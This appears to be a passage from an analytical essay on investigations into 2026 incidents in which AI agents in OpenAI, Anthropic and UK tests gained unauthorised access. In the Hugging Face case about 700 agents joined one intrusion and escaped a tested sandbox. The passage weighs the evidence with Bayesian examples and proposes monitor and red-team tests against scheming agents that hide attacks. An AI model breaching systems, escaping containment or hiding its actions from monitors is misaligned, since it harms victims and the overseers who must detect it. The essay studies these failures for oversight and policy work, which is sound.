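Investigators inside a company can look for things that nobody has posted, but only within the limits the company sets. OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days, then brought them back twice because the data was incomplete. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI limited the period to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first message boards in May and the later break-in at OpenAI itself. The investigators also couldn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and both questions matter a great deal for predicting the next incident.

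OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also say they worried that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it shows how an investigator's need for future access can influence what the public reads.

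The way the transcripts were chosen also limits what they can show. OpenAI picked the first set, of about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion. The larger set that followed came from agents that had used the main message board. The investigators believe these transcripts cover slightly more than 90 per cent of the activity on that board, so they are a good record of the attack, but they poorly represent the tens of thousands of agents launched in those tests, most of which never joined. An agent that saw a way to cheat and quietly declined would probably be missing.

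Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. One early chart omitted a large amount of data, and the model once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

For a fuller investigation, METR says outside researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The OpenAI investigators had most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers, but they couldn't run the main model, and its training was outside their remit. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It lasts eight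 weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

The European Commission can investigate AI companies without their invitation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. By 6 December it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. It wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring. The Commission's AI Office sent them after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

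Formal investigations could add the most evidence on whether developers apply safeguards. The Commission could ask both companies, in the same terms and for the same period, which tests had monitors and how quickly staff responded to alerts. Their answers would be much easier to compare than the accounts each company chose to publish. But legal experts doubt that the EU's AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The possible fine of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it may also make them less willing to report the next incident voluntarily.

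### Why the incident rates can't be pooled

With so few incidents, it is tempting to combine the tests and calculate an overall rate. The UK tests had unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's first search found unauthorised access in six of 141,006. Together they give

(10 + 6) ÷ (122 + 141,006) ≈ 1 in 8,800.

The combined rate doesn't accurately describe either set of tests. The UK agents went wrong at more than 700 times that rate, which depends mostly on how many uneventful runs Anthropic happened to search. The UK agents also had far more opportunity to go wrong. Both sets of agents lacked the usual misuse filters, so neither set's rate applies to products that have them.

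The incident rates from Anthropic's two searches aren't comparable. The first search found three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a wider search that found four incidents, or one in about 120 million transcripts. The second rate is about 2,600 times lower because that search covered far more transcripts, so the difference isn't evidence that Claude had become safer.

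People also count the incidents themselves in different ways. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an AI-generated database entry, treats the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July as one event. Anthropic counts three incidents in six runs. At Hugging Face, about 700 agents took part in one attack, many of them by copying a single agent's discovery. Statisticians allow for such copying by estimating how many independent observations a group is worth. If *n* is the number of observations and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the effective number is

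*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

700 agents with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as two independent agents. The attack was still just as serious, but it is much weaker evidence of how a separate group of agents would behave than 700 independent attacks would be.

The disclosures were also connected. Anthropic searched for cases because of OpenAI's announcement, and found its fourth while preparing for METR's investigation. Most of the news came within a few weeks, but the intrusions had happened between January and July, so the cluster of headlines is not evidence of a sudden outbreak. The UK incident was different because the agents' behaviour there was new.

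### A likelihood-ratio example

Even if the incidents can't give a reliable rate, they can still change how confident someone should be in a claim. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves confidence unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

Take the claim that developers will apply safeguards everywhere in time, and suppose that someone starts out 50 per cent confident in it. That person thinks an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion had a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is one third, and confidence falls to

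(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25 per cent.

Now take the claim that safeguards would hold against a schemer if developers applied them. The intrusion is much weaker evidence here, since the monitors that might have caught the agents weren't running. It isn't quite irrelevant, because the sandbox was in use and failed. With probabilities of 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, confidence falls only to

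(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent.

If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true falls from 25 per cent to about 11 per cent. Most of the fall comes from doubt about whether companies will apply the safeguards.

Connected disclosures are easy to count twice. Someone who treated Anthropic's incidents as a second, independent piece of evidence with the same likelihood ratio would lower their confidence in the first claim, that developers will apply safeguards in time, from 25 per cent to 10 per cent. But once Anthropic had decided to search, it might well have found something whether or not that claim is true. With probabilities of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, confidence would fall only to about 22 per cent.

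Selection can weaken the evidence even more, because careful developers may have fewer incidents but notice and publish more of them. Suppose that an incident has a probability of 0.2 if developers will apply safeguards in time and 0.6 if they won't, and that the public hears of 90 per cent of incidents in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. The probability of a published incident is then 0.18 either way:

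0.2 × 0.9 = 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

The likelihood ratio is 1, so the publication should not change the estimate. This correction matters most for incidents that companies find in their own records and disclose voluntarily, such as those in Anthropic's system cards. It matters less for the Hugging Face intrusion, which the victim detected and announced before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

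### How the three readings would choose the numbers

People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about the inputs. The table gives one plausible set of inputs for each reading, starting from a probability of 50 per cent for each claim. In each pair, the first probability assumes the claim is true and the second assumes it is false.

| Reading | Applied in time | New belief | Would hold if applied | New belief |
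|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of containment | 0.4 and 0.6 | 40% | 0.45 and 0.5 | 47% |
| A warning | 0.2 and 0.6 | 25% | 0.2 and 0.5 | 29% |
| A different adversary | 0.2 and 0.6 | 25% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |

On the containment reading, companies could still learn in time after an early accident, and the sandbox's failure is mostly a reason to build a better one. Some who blame the operators would judge the companies more harshly. Khlaaf thinks OpenAI neglected very basic precautions, and might put the first number well below 0.4.

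If safeguards were good enough to hold a schemer, a reader who sees the incidents as a warning would be surprised that agents with no hidden plan broke out of a tested sandbox. This is why the fourth column has 0.2. A reader who thinks the incidents involved the wrong adversary would not change the second belief but could still worry about the first, because a company that leaves its monitors off does so regardless of what its agents are trying to achieve.

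Multiplying the two probabilities gives 19 per cent for the containment reading, 7 per cent for the warning and 12.5 per cent for a different adversary. All three are below the starting figure of 25 per cent, and they differ because of judgements that better evidence could partly settle.

The inputs about application are the easiest to improve. Auditors could record what share of each company's tests had working monitors before July and again a year later. If companies that had incidents then closed the gaps, early accidents would look like a normal part of learning, and 0.4 would be a reasonable input. If the gaps remained, 0.4 would look too high.

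To test the second claim, researchers could run the same monitor against two red teams, only one of which tries to hide its attacks. If the monitor caught 95 per cent of the open team's attacks and 90 per cent of the hidden team's, results from conspicuous agents like July's would be a useful guide to careful ones. If it caught only 20 per cent of the hidden team's attacks, there would be a much stronger case for dismissing the incidents as evidence about detection. The comparison would still depend on how well the hidden team imitated a schemer.

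Researchers could also estimate how many incidents are missing from the record, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Two teams search the same transcripts independently. If one finds 30 incidents, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, the estimated total is

30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40.

Together, the teams have found 35 different incidents, so about five remain undiscovered. METR's access to Anthropic's transcripts could make such a comparison possible. But the estimate assumes that every incident is equally easy to find, and both teams would probably miss incidents that an agent had deliberately hidden.
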